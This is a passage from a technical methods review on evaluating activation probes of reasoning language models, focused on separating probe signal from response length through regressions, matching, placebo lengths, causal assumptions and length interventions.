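The researchers divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. They cut the wrong traces at the start, after steps 1 and 2, and after every second step after that. They had the model continue 8 times from each cut, or 16 times at some cuts. The share of continuations that end in the right answer estimates how recoverable the trace still is at that cut.

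A low share at one cut can be bad luck. If the model has a 20% chance of success from some point, eight independent continuations will all fail 17% of the time. The researchers therefore assigned to each point the highest share found there or at any later cut, which they call the best reachable value. The failing step is the first step at which this value is 0.1 or lower. Suppose the continuations from one trace give these results:

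| Cut after step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations that succeed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The failing step is step 8. The zero after step 4 doesn't count, because the model could still succeed two steps later.

This procedure sorts wrong traces into three types. In a capability gap, the best reachable value is 0.1 or lower from the start. In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 to the end. The remaining traces, which can be called mid-trace failures, are recoverable at first but not later, and only they have a failing step to find. Mid-trace failures make up 39% of the smaller model's wrong traces and 38% of the larger model's, while near misses make up 5% and 9%.

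The labels are noisy. In a check against a deeper reference, agreement was 75% with 16 continuations and 64% with 8. The labels also depend partly on length. The researchers stopped each continuation after 4,096 tokens, so a trace counts as unrecoverable if the model would need another 6,000 tokens to correct it.

### The probes and the rule on the same traces

For a trace with L steps, the length rule predicts that the failing step is

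t = round(f(L − 1)).

The length-only rule places the failing step a fixed fraction f of the way through a trace. The researchers chose f using other problems, to get as many predictions as possible within two steps of the failing step, and scored the probes by the same measure. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a 21-step trace, which is counted as correct if the failing step is anywhere from 13 to 17. The median failing step comes 70% of the way through the smaller model's traces and 75% of the way through the larger one's.

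The main probe compared with the length-only rule was a small transformer trained to predict the failing step directly. It reads activations from every step of a finished trace and gives each step a probability of being the failing one. The researchers trained it ten times, with five random starting points under each of two settings. In five more runs, they left out of training every problem that appears in a separate collection of 818 labelled traces, then tested the probe on those traces. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe trained to predict the success rates of continuations, and they calculated the failing step from its predictions.

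| Test | Probe hits | Length rule hits | Runs in which the probe did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, probe trained to find the step | 46.3% and 45.2% (two settings) | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, same design, separate collection | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 8B, probe trained on success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

All ten runs used the same training and test problems, so the result of 0 in 10 is less decisive than it sounds. Under the better setting, the probe was on average 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the rule, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points behind to 1.4 ahead. The probe was therefore about as accurate as the rule and is unlikely to have a large advantage.

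Averaging the five probes trained under one setting beat the length-only rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0), and doing the same under the other setting beat it by 1.7 points (interval −0.7 to 4.0). Averaging cancels random differences between training runs, which makes a weak signal easier to detect. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the two leads are similar, so the gain is most likely real and about two points, though it needs to be confirmed on new problems.

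The scoring may have understated the single probes' accuracy. The researchers fitted the rule to get the most hits within two steps, but they took each probe's most probable step as its prediction. Suppose a probe gives step 4 a probability of 16%, steps 3 and 5 8% each, and steps 11 to 16 11% each. Its prediction would be step 4, which would be a hit 32% of the time, while step 13 would be a hit 55% of the time. Picking the step with the most total probability within two steps of it would have been a fairer use of the probe and would have required no new training.

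The 8B result is weaker evidence about activations, because that probe never trained on the failing step. The same design also did much worse than the rule on the 4B model, scoring 36.4% against the rule's 48.1%. It predicts that the failing step is the first one after which all its estimated success rates are 0.1 or lower. When a probe can't tell hopeless points from recoverable ones, its training favors estimates in between, which may never fall that low. If they never do, the researchers count the trace as a miss.

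An indexing error also affected all the probes. The researchers read each step's activations up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not rerun the tests with corrected positions.

Finding the first incorrect step would not contradict these results, because a model can correct that error and then ruin the answer at a later step. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) found that activations at the first annotated error usually lie well outside the range seen at correct steps, and that later activations partly return to that range.

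### Whether the rule is a fair rival

The length rule needs a finished trace to make a prediction. This gives it no advantage over the probes in the table, which also use finished traces, so the comparison is fair for diagnosing a failure afterwards, for example to decide where the model should resume. A probe that had learned only to pick the step three quarters of the way through a trace would do about as well as the probes in the table.

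A monitor that has to stop a model mid-response needs a different baseline, because the final length is still unknown. The baseline can use the number of tokens so far, the text so far and the model's token probabilities. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compared a baseline of this kind with a probe for predicting final correctness. After eight tokens, prefix length and next-token entropy together had an AUROC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe's. But prefix length is a weak baseline when researchers cut every trace at the same token, because it hardly varies. A probe reading the same tokens may also have access to the estimate of remaining length that Merzouk and colleagues found, which would let it approximate the length rule before the trace ends.

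### The study's other controls for length and position

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe, which they call the confidence probe, to predict whether the final answer was right. They used it to compare types of failure and to compare individual steps, with a different control for each comparison.

| Measure | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for final correctness | 0.814 | 0.729 | 0.809 | 0.722 |
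| Miss rate, mid-trace failures minus near misses | 0.224 | 0.037 | 0.349 | 0.125 |
| Predicted correctness, failing step minus other steps | −0.021 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.005 |

The researchers used regression to remove five variables from the probe's log odds (the raw score before its conversion to a probability): trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC's margin over chance fell by just over a quarter. This drop can't be attributed entirely to trace length, because the regression also removed the other four variables. The researchers also didn't apply the same adjustment to the correctness labels, so the drop includes the shrinkage that one-sided residualising causes.

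In the second row, a miss is a wrong answer that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right. The 8B probe missed 81.5% of mid-trace failures but only 46.6% of near misses. Mid-trace failures might start from harder positions, so the researchers compared the two types of failure within four bins of the best reachable value at the start. The miss rates still differed by 19 to 30 percentage points for the 4B model and 34 to 39 for the 8B model.

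They then fitted a logistic model that predicted a miss from failure type, starting value, trace length, answer position and problem difficulty. For each trace, they calculated how much the predicted chance of a miss would rise if its type changed from near miss to mid-trace failure and nothing else did. The average rise was 0.037 for the 4B model and 0.125 for the 8B model. Since the bins had barely reduced the gap, most of the reduction probably comes from length, answer position and difficulty, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

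Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided to count this difference as an effect only if it exceeded 0.08. The whole 8B interval (0.104 to 0.143) is above that minimum, while the 4B interval (0.012 to 0.064) is above zero but below the minimum, which is evidence of a real but small difference. When they removed problems with yes/no or letter answers, the 4B interval widened to between 0.009 and 0.085, so it is unclear whether the difference reaches the minimum.

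The third row of the table concerns individual steps. The confidence probe's predicted correctness is lower at the failing step than elsewhere in the trace. This drop could reflect the step's position rather than the failure itself, because failing steps come late and a probe's score may drift as a wrong trace goes on. The researchers therefore used position-matched steps, which are other steps in the same trace whose relative position is within 0.15 of the failing step's. If step 15 of a 21-step trace is the failing step, its relative position is 15/20, or 0.75, and the other steps from 12 to 18 qualify.

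The 4B difference disappeared in the comparison with these steps, and the 8B difference shrank to half a percentage point. The 8B difference is still clearly different from zero because the comparison covers 7,277 traces, but it is far too small to locate a step.

However, this control can understate a lasting drop. Suppose predicted correctness is 0.60 at the three matched steps before the failure, and 0.50 at the failing step and the three matched steps after it. The six matched steps average 0.55, so the measured difference is 0.05, half the true drop. Comparing the steps before and after the failure would avoid this, if the change over the same positions in near misses of similar length is subtracted.

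### Beating length and adding to length

The length rule is a length-only baseline, and there are two ways to compare a probe with such a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define them as

baselined: performance(probe) − performance(baseline)

conditional: performance(baseline + probe) − performance(baseline).

One test is whether the probe separates right from wrong answers better than length does, and a second is whether adding the probe to length improves the separation. Suppose right and wrong answers differ by 1.5 standard deviations in length and by 1 in probe score, and that length and score vary independently within each group. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.86 and the probe alone has 0.76, which is 0.10 lower. Combining them gives 0.90, so the probe adds 0.04 to length.

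The choice between baselined and conditional probing can change a conclusion about activations. In the language model RoBERTa, baselined probing suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the rest lasts into deeper layers.

If a probe predicts better than a well-fitted length baseline, adding the probe to that baseline must also improve its predictions, because the combined model could ignore length and use the probe alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* didn't fit a combined model, but its probe beat prompt length by a wide margin, which implies that a combined model would also improve greatly on length alone. This argument fails if the baseline is too simple. For example, when accuracy peaks at a middle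 length, a probe can beat a straight-line baseline just by representing length more flexibly.

The text baseline that Subhnil and colleagues used to predict final correctness shows how much a probe's lead depends on how the baseline is fitted. The baseline has eleven features, including the number of sentences and their average length, which together give the length of the trace. With gradient-boosted decision trees, it had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, and the confidence probe beat it by 0.035 and 0.036. Logistic regression on the same features would have raised those leads to 0.059 and 0.071.

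The difference matters because the researchers had set a margin of 0.05 in advance. They credit a probe with using information in the activations only if it beats the strongest baseline by at least that much and the interval excludes zero. The confidence probe falls short against the boosted trees but would have passed against the logistic regression. But adding its score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.037 and 0.041, with intervals well above zero, which is good evidence that the probe captures information the eleven features lack. A margin on the probe's lead is better suited to deciding whether to use the probe instead of the baseline.

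For the failing step, the researchers tested only whether a probe beats length. In each of the ten 4B runs, one method found the step and the other missed it in 32% to 37% of traces, with each method succeeding alone about equally often. Always picking the right method would find roughly 63% of the steps. This is an upper limit, not evidence that the probe adds information, because two methods can complement each other by luck. A direct test would score each step by adding the logarithm of its probability from length alone to a fitted weight times the logarithm of its probability from the probe, then count how often the top-scoring step is the failing one on new problems.

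### Measuring the increase on held-out problems

For a correctness probe with score s and response length L, the two models to compare are

length only: P(right) = σ(g(L))

length plus probe: P(right) = σ(g(L) + γs),

where g is a flexible curve and γ is the weight on the probe. The researcher fits both on one set of problems and measures the increase in AUROC on another. The scores used to estimate γ should come from probes that did not train on those responses, since a probe's scores on its own training data look too good and would earn too much weight. Training a new probe with length supplied as an input may give a larger increase, because the probe no longer needs to represent length itself.

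Splitting the traces by response instead of by problem can change the conclusion. When Subhnil and colleagues did this as a check, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. The adjusted difference in miss rates for the 4B model rose from 0.037 to 0.085, just above the preset minimum, while the difference for the 8B model hardly changed.

Medical statisticians have argued over how to test such an increase, because they often ask whether a new blood marker improves on established risk factors. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated samples of 500 patients. Under one set of conditions, a test of the marker's regression coefficient detected a useful marker in 90% of samples, while the usual test for comparing two AUROCs detected it in only 36%. They suspect this was mainly because the models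 were fitted and scored on the same patients. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, reply that the simulations misused the AUROC test.

Enserro and Miller (2025) recommend a percentile bootstrap for estimating the size of the increase in AUROC in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*. This method takes the middle 95% of the increases found in resampled data. With language models, the resampling should draw whole problems. Enserro and Miller also warn that a real predictor may barely raise the AUROC when the baseline is already strong.

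A fixed margin is therefore harder to pass on tasks where length alone already predicts correctness well. For example, a probe that separates right from wrong answers by one standard deviation, independently of length, adds 0.17 to a length-only AUROC of 0.60. It adds only 0.03 to a length-only AUROC of 0.90, which is within the range Althoubi found on MATH-500, and so fails a margin of 0.05. Reporting the probe's coefficient as well helps. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does this for models' ratings of their own effort and ability, which still predicted correctness after the analysis accounted for length.

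Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes dividing the increase from adding activations by the headroom, the gap between what the baseline predicts and the best that any predictor could do with the full input. In one experiment, transformers had to combine the results of simulated studies, so the best possible score was known. When the data changed, the share of the headroom recovered stayed at 0.95, because the increase and the headroom both fell, from 0.58 to 0.31 and from 0.62 to 0.33 (in shares of variance explained). The increase alone would have suggested a worse representation.

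The best possible score for finding the failing step is unknown, which makes it harder to divide by headroom. If label noise limits every method to 75% hits, the averaged probes' 2.6-point lead over the length rule is 9% of the available improvement. If the limit is 55%, the lead is about a third of the available improvement.

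## What a gap that shrinks, survives or reverses can mean

Length controls had different effects in these studies. The AUROC of Althoubi's hedge count fell from 0.807 to slightly below chance, U-Lens kept most of its margin over chance within length bins, and the correlation between difficulty and directness changed sign. Researchers tend to attribute a gap to length if it shrinks under a control, and to conclude that length didn't cause it if it survives.

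The same length correction can affect different statistics of the same responses differently. Gjølbye and colleagues applied theirs to two other statistics of the same programming traces, both of which estimate how many dimensions a path occupies. The first uses the distances between neighbouring points, and its median correlation with difficulty in the reasoning models went from −0.41 to +0.03. The second is the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the path's variance, and its correlation went from +0.65 to +0.18. That number can't exceed the number of sampled points minus one, so longer traces can reach higher values. The correction also reversed the correlation for directness, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on how each statistic is built.

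### The same inference about reaction time

Neuroscientists draw the same conclusions about reaction time. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* explains that brain responses often grow with the duration of a stimulus, so activity may differ between two conditions only because people take longer on one of them.

Wisniewski, Forstmann and Brass (2019), in *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, argue that if reaction times explain the decoding, accuracy should fall once they are regressed out. On each trial, 35 people chose between two rules for matching pictures to buttons, and a classifier predicted the chosen rule from brain activity before the picture appeared. Using activity in the parietal cortex, the classifier was right 54.61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then added reaction time to their model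 of each person's brain activity. Accuracy was again 54.61%, and they concluded that reaction time couldn't explain the result.

The control had little to remove, because average reaction times hardly differed between the rules. The Bayes factor was 0.01, meaning that the data were about 100 times more likely if there was no difference. This is much stronger evidence than a non-significant association, which some papers quoted by *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* use to dismiss a possible confound. The control was still worth running, because one person could be slower with the first rule and another with the second, and a classifier trained separately on each person could use that difference. But all four accuracies and their standard errors that Wisniewski and colleagues report after the correction match the earlier ones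 to two decimals. Adding a variable normally changes at least a few classifications, so some of these figures may be misprints.

They state that if reaction time explains the decoding, regressing it out should lower accuracy. But a fall in accuracy wouldn't show that reaction time is the explanation, because other things can lower accuracy too. Unchanged accuracy rules out that explanation only if the regression removed the whole effect of reaction time, which requires a suitable curve and a good measure.

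### One model that fits opposite conclusions

A small model shows how far the inference can go wrong. Let Y be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let S be some internal state of the language model, L the response's length and R the readout, all in standardised units:

S = Y + e

L = S + u

R = S.

Here e is random variation with variance 1, and u is further, independent variation with variance v. The readout measures S perfectly, and wrong answers average 1 unit higher on S than right ones, so the raw gap in the readout is 1.

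A joint regression predicts the readout from correctness and length together. Among right answers alone, or wrong answers alone, S and L have a covariance of 1 and L has a variance of 1 + v, so the readout rises by 1/(1 + v) for each unit of length. Wrong answers are also 1 unit longer on average. The regression therefore attributes 1/(1 + v) of the gap to length and leaves

1 − 1/(1 + v) = v/(1 + v).

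The table gives the results for two values of v. The AUROCs are calculated assuming that e and u follow bell curves. Without any control, the readout's AUROC is 0.76.

| | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and S among right or wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Gap left after adjusting for length | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Readout's AUROC among answers of equal length | 0.58 | 0.66 |
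| AUROC of length alone | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Suppose that S is the model's doubt about its answer and that the readout measures this doubt perfectly. Doubt makes the model keep checking, which lengthens the response, but length has no effect on doubt. If v is 0.1, adjusting for length removes 91% of the gap, and length alone predicts errors almost as well as the readout does. A researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that the readout was measuring length.

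Now suppose S is only the number of reasoning steps, and v is 0.5 because some steps take more words than others. The readout is then a step count, and token count is a noisy measure of the same thing. Even so, a third of the gap survives, and the researcher would probably conclude that the readout contains information beyond length.

If v were 0.5 for doubt and 0.1 for the step count, the researcher would be roughly right both times. The equations are the same whatever S stands for, so the size of the remaining gap shows only how closely token count follows S. More data, narrower bins or a more flexible curve would not help, because the model's relationships are already linear. When v is close to zero, the model predicts the fall in the hedge count's AUROC to about chance, whether hedges reflect doubt or merely accumulate.

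*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses causal diagrams to explain this problem in general terms, under the name overcontrol bias. If the label affects the readout through doubt, then doubt is a mediator, and length is an effect of that mediator. Controlling for length therefore partly controls for doubt as well, which removes some of the relationship the researcher wanted to measure.

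### Other reasons for a smaller gap

A gap can also stop being significant without shrinking much. Suppose a gap of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.15. Adjusting for length lowers the gap to 0.30 and raises the standard error to 0.21, as expected when length and the label correlate at 0.7. The gap falls by only a quarter, but it goes from 2.7 standard errors above zero to 1.4. A researcher should therefore report an interval for the change, which requires calculating both gaps on each bootstrap sample.

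*Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* separates the effect of matching from the effect of losing data. People respond more slowly when a display contains conflicting information, and part of the frontal cortex is more active. After the researchers matched trials with and without conflict on reaction time, they found no difference in activity. The difference was significantly smaller in the matched trials than in a subsample they had not matched, so reaction time explains at least part of the difference in activity.

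The same study warns that a small difference may remain undetected. It also notes that activity could rise with reaction time because of attention, arousal or effort, and matching on reaction time can't show which of these is responsible. Similarly, matching on response length can't show why a model's internal activity varies with length.

Matching also changes the mix of responses. To see how much this matters, a researcher can fit the same joint regression to all the responses and then to only the matched ones. Both estimates adjust for length, so if they clearly differ, either the matched responses are unlike the rest or the regression models the effect of length with the wrong curve.

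Some controls shrink a gap by construction. Removing length from the readout but not from the label multiplies the gap by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between length and the label. If a covariate coincides with the label, removing it eliminates the gap.

### Placebo lengths

A placebo covariate can measure how much of a drop in the gap comes from the method of controlling for length. It should have the same relationship to the label as length does, but no other connection to the readout. The easiest way to make one is to shuffle the lengths among the right answers and, separately, among the wrong ones. Each group keeps its distribution of lengths, but a response's shuffled length is related to its activations only through the label. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis with the shuffled lengths, preferably many times.

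In the model above, with v = 0.1 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gaps would be as follows:

| Method | Gap with real lengths | Average gap with placebo lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Joint regression | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Removing length from the readout only | 0.07 | 0.81 |

The placebo shows that the one-sided method would remove 19% of the gap even if length had no other connection to the readout. The rest of the drop depends on such a connection.

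A placebo that shuffles lengths within each group works well with matching. Each group keeps the same set of lengths, so matching on the shuffled lengths keeps exactly as many responses as matching on the real ones. If the AUROC becomes just as unstable with the placebo, the cause is the smaller sample.

A placebo would also have exposed the problem in the study by Sahoo and colleagues. If they had given each of the three reasoning types an arbitrary code and regressed out those codes instead of the benchmarks, the probe's performance would still have fallen to chance.

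But a placebo can't show whether length is a confound or a mediator, because in either case, controlling for real lengths would produce a larger drop than controlling for shuffled ones.

Another test is whether length can be decoded at all. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, people took longer over questions about themselves than over questions about someone else. A classifier distinguished the two from brain activity with 63.1% accuracy, but it distinguished slow blocks from fast ones with only 51.7% accuracy, which was not significantly above chance. The researchers concluded that reaction time was unlikely to explain the main result.

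A probe on a language model would rarely pass this test, because activations nearly always contain information about length. A more useful check is whether the probe's score correlates with length among right answers alone and among wrong answers alone. If it correlates in neither group, length is an unlikely explanation for the gap. A strong correlation proves little, since the model above gives the same values, 0.95 or 0.82, whether S is doubt or a step count.

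### Why a gap can survive when length explains it

A length control can fail because it uses the wrong curve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* applied its length-adjusted regression to hedging words and to other features of the text, including the number of different words divided by the total number of words. At equal length, this ratio was 0.004 lower for right answers than for wrong ones on one set of puzzles and 0.041 higher on another. Both differences were statistically significant.

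The ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. If a logarithm doesn't describe that fall accurately, some effect of length remains, and its direction can depend on the range of lengths in each set. The models may also have failed in different ways on the two sets. Comparing texts of equal length, or counting distinct words only in the first 500 words of each text, would help decide between these explanations.

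Very narrow length bins make a curve unnecessary. *Settle* (2026), a study of when a model can stop reasoning, used partial traces from MATH-500 to predict whether the model's current answer was right and would stay right. The number of tokens so far had an AUROC of 0.522 within 256-token bins and 0.506 within 64-token bins; for traces of the same length, it is exactly 0.500. The study's own predictors scored between 0.80 and 0.82 within such bins, so a poor correction for elapsed length can't explain their performance. However, the comparisons were between different traces, so the predictors could still have used the difficulty of the problem or an estimate of the remaining length.

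A gap can also survive because the control is a poor measure of the real confound. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, so 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature. The false relationship was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

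More data makes this error more likely, because leftover confounding is easier to detect in a larger sample. In another set of calculations by Westfall and Yarkoni, the measures had a reliability of 0.8, which researchers usually consider acceptable. The false positive rate, which was meant to be 5%, was 9% with 120 cases and 25% with 30,000, even though the assumed correlations were much weaker in the larger sample. In the step-count example with v = 0.5, the remaining gap would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero with 100 responses and 8.5 with 1,000. A very small p-value is therefore no evidence that the readout measures anything besides length.

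Software counts tokens exactly, so the error comes from using token count to represent something else, such as the number of steps or the length the model predicted. Merzouk and colleagues found that new responses to the same arithmetic prompt differed in length by dozens of tokens, so the length of one response is a noisy measure of the model's length estimate at the end of the prompt. For a probe that reads the end of the prompt, a researcher can average the lengths of several responses. In the statistical model, averaging six reduces v from 0.5 to 0.083 and the remaining gap from 0.33 to 0.08. If averaging more responses barely changed a gap in real data, noise in individual lengths would not explain why the gap survived.

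How much of a gap poor measurement can explain also depends on how reliably length measures the variable it stands for. If the readout reflects only that variable, the share of the gap that survives a joint regression is 1 minus the reliability, calculated within the right answers or within the wrong answers rather than across both. For a third of the gap to survive, the reliability would have to be about 0.67. If it is at least 0.9, imperfect measurement can account for no more than a tenth of the original gap. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which can include reliability in the estimate.

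### Two kinds of reversal

Suppose the readout rises by 0.5 when an answer is wrong but falls by 0.8 for each unit of length, and wrong answers are 1 unit longer. The raw gap is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, but the gap at equal length is +0.5. Statisticians call this suppression because length hides or, as here, reverses the relationship between error and the readout. The adjusted sign correctly describes how the readout differs between right and wrong answers of the same length.

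A reversal can also arise when the control itself creates a relationship. Change the earlier model so that the readout responds only half as strongly to the label:

L = Y + e + u

R = 0.5Y + e.

Here e could be how intricate the problem is, which raises both length and the readout. The raw gap is 0.5. The regression still attributes 1/(1 + v) to length, so the adjusted gap is 0.5 − 1/(1 + v). This is −0.41 when v is 0.1 and −0.17 when v is 0.5.

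In this example, error raises the readout by 0.5 and length doesn't affect it, so the raw gap has the correct sign and the negative adjusted gap is misleading. The adjusted gap is negative because a right answer as long as a wrong one usually has another reason for its length, such as an intricate problem, and intricacy also raises the readout.

Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known case from medicine. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight, they die less often. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, and others, such as malnutrition and birth defects, can be more dangerous. A low-weight baby whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to have one of those other problems. Smoking and the other causes appear related among low-weight babies because selecting on a shared effect makes its causes appear related.

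The directness result could be either kind of reversal. Length could be hiding a real tendency for hard problems to have more direct paths, or, as in the wandering example, comparing traces of equal length could create that tendency. The change of sign alone doesn't make either explanation more likely.

### Stating the causal assumption first

The right control depends on what causes what, which a regression table can't show. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* makes this point about research on how well people judge their own performance, where researchers often equalise performance between conditions, statistically or by adjusting the task. It argues that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest can introduce bias as easily as remove it.

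A researcher should therefore write down the assumed causes before looking at the adjusted result. Depending on those causes, the same adjustment can remove a distortion, remove part of the signal or create a false relationship, sometimes more than one of these in the same data.

The assumptions needed also depend on the claim. Someone who wants to flag wrong answers may only need to know whether the probe improves predictions that already use length, which they can test on held-out data without assuming anything about causes. They would need a causal assumption to claim that length produced the gap or that the activations represent correctness.

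Adjusting for a mediator such as length is appropriate if the researcher wants only the effect that does not pass through it, which Cinelli and colleagues call the controlled direct effect. That estimate is still biased if something unmeasured affects both length and the readout, as intricacy did in the second example of a reversal.

### Changing the length of responses to the same problem

An experiment can test these assumptions by changing length directly. For example, a researcher could sample many responses to each problem, with the prompt randomly asking for either a brief or a full explanation. Because the instruction is assigned at random, difficulty can't explain any difference in the readout between the two sets of responses.

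The explanations make different predictions about what happens when the model is told to write more. In the first model with v = 0.1, the readout rises by 0.91 per unit of length among right answers and among wrong ones. If length itself raises the readout, making responses one unit longer should raise it by a similar amount. If doubt drives both length and the readout, and the instruction leaves doubt unchanged, the readout should stay the same. If the readout counts steps, it should rise when the model adds steps but not when it uses more words for each one. A researcher can distinguish these last two cases by asking the model for fuller sentences in some responses and an additional check of the result in others.

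The comparison should include all responses given under each instruction, even those that ignored it. Selecting only the responses that became longer would bring back the original confound, because the model may follow the instruction more often on some problems than on others. A third group should receive an instruction of similar length about something else, such as formatting, because any change to the prompt can affect the activations.

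The main weakness of using instructions to change response length is that they can change more than length. A model told to be brief may skip checks that would have caught a mistake, which changes both its accuracy and its uncertainty. Adding filler to a finished response, while keeping the question and answer fixed, avoids this problem but produces text the model would not have written. Results are therefore more convincing when they agree across several ways of changing length.

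A token limit is simpler but cruder, because cutting a response short can also change its label. A better method is to let the model finish, grade the complete answer, and then calculate the readout from only the first 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of the same response. If a max-pooled score rises with the cutoff by the same amount for right and wrong answers, the rise is unrelated to error. Varying the cutoff tests the combined effect of pooling, position and accumulated content, because all three change with it.

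Switching a model's reasoning mode on or off also changes response length while the weights and the problem stay the same. When Althoubi did this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a higher probability assigned by the model to its answer predicted that the answer was correct with reasoning off and wrong with reasoning on. Differences in training can't explain that reversal, but it could come from length or from anything else that changes when a model reasons before answering.

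An intervention that changes accuracy also changes which problems have wrong answers. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree, so a problem counted only if it had at least two wrong answers. On MATH-500, 25 problems qualified with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off. Across all the datasets and both model sizes, wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning on, by a median of 0.133. The median was 0.124 when the comparison was restricted to problems that qualified in both modes, so the difference in problems was not the main cause. A test of length should also repeat its comparison using only the problems that qualify in both conditions.

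Gjølbye and colleagues intervened on the activations more directly by steering models along the direction their probes had found for difficulty. The shape of the path did not change in step with steering strength, so that direction probably doesn't control path shape. They leave open what does.

### Combining and comparing the controls

Researchers can combine controls that remove different things. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) samples 16 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. It subtracts each problem's average from the confidence scores and from the logarithms of length, then fits one slope across all problems to predict the centered scores from the centered log lengths. It subtracts these predictions from the centered scores and uses the residuals to calculate the AUROC within each problem.

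This removes difficulty and the fitted effect of length, but it keeps some weaknesses of regression. The single slope assumes that length has the same effect on every problem. The method also removes length only from the score, which shrinks any real gap. Responses that reach the 8,192-token limit before the reasoning ends count as wrong, and repeating the analysis without them would show how much the limit matters.

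None of the three families of control can tell a confound from a mediator. They do differ in what they remove and what they require:

| Control | Removes | Assumes | Costs | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on length | The relationship with length that the fitted curve describes | The right curve and a good measure of length | Larger standard errors in a joint regression; a smaller real gap if only the readout is corrected | Effects the curve misses, differences in spread, and difficulty |
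| Length matching or binning | Most differences in length between the groups, whatever the curve | Enough right and wrong answers of similar length | Discarded responses and a different mix of lengths | Length differences within pairs or bins, and difficulty |
| Comparison within a problem | Difficulty and everything else that is the same for every answer to a problem | Several answers per problem, some right and some wrong | More sampling, and the loss of problems that the model always or never solves | Length differences between answers to the same problem |
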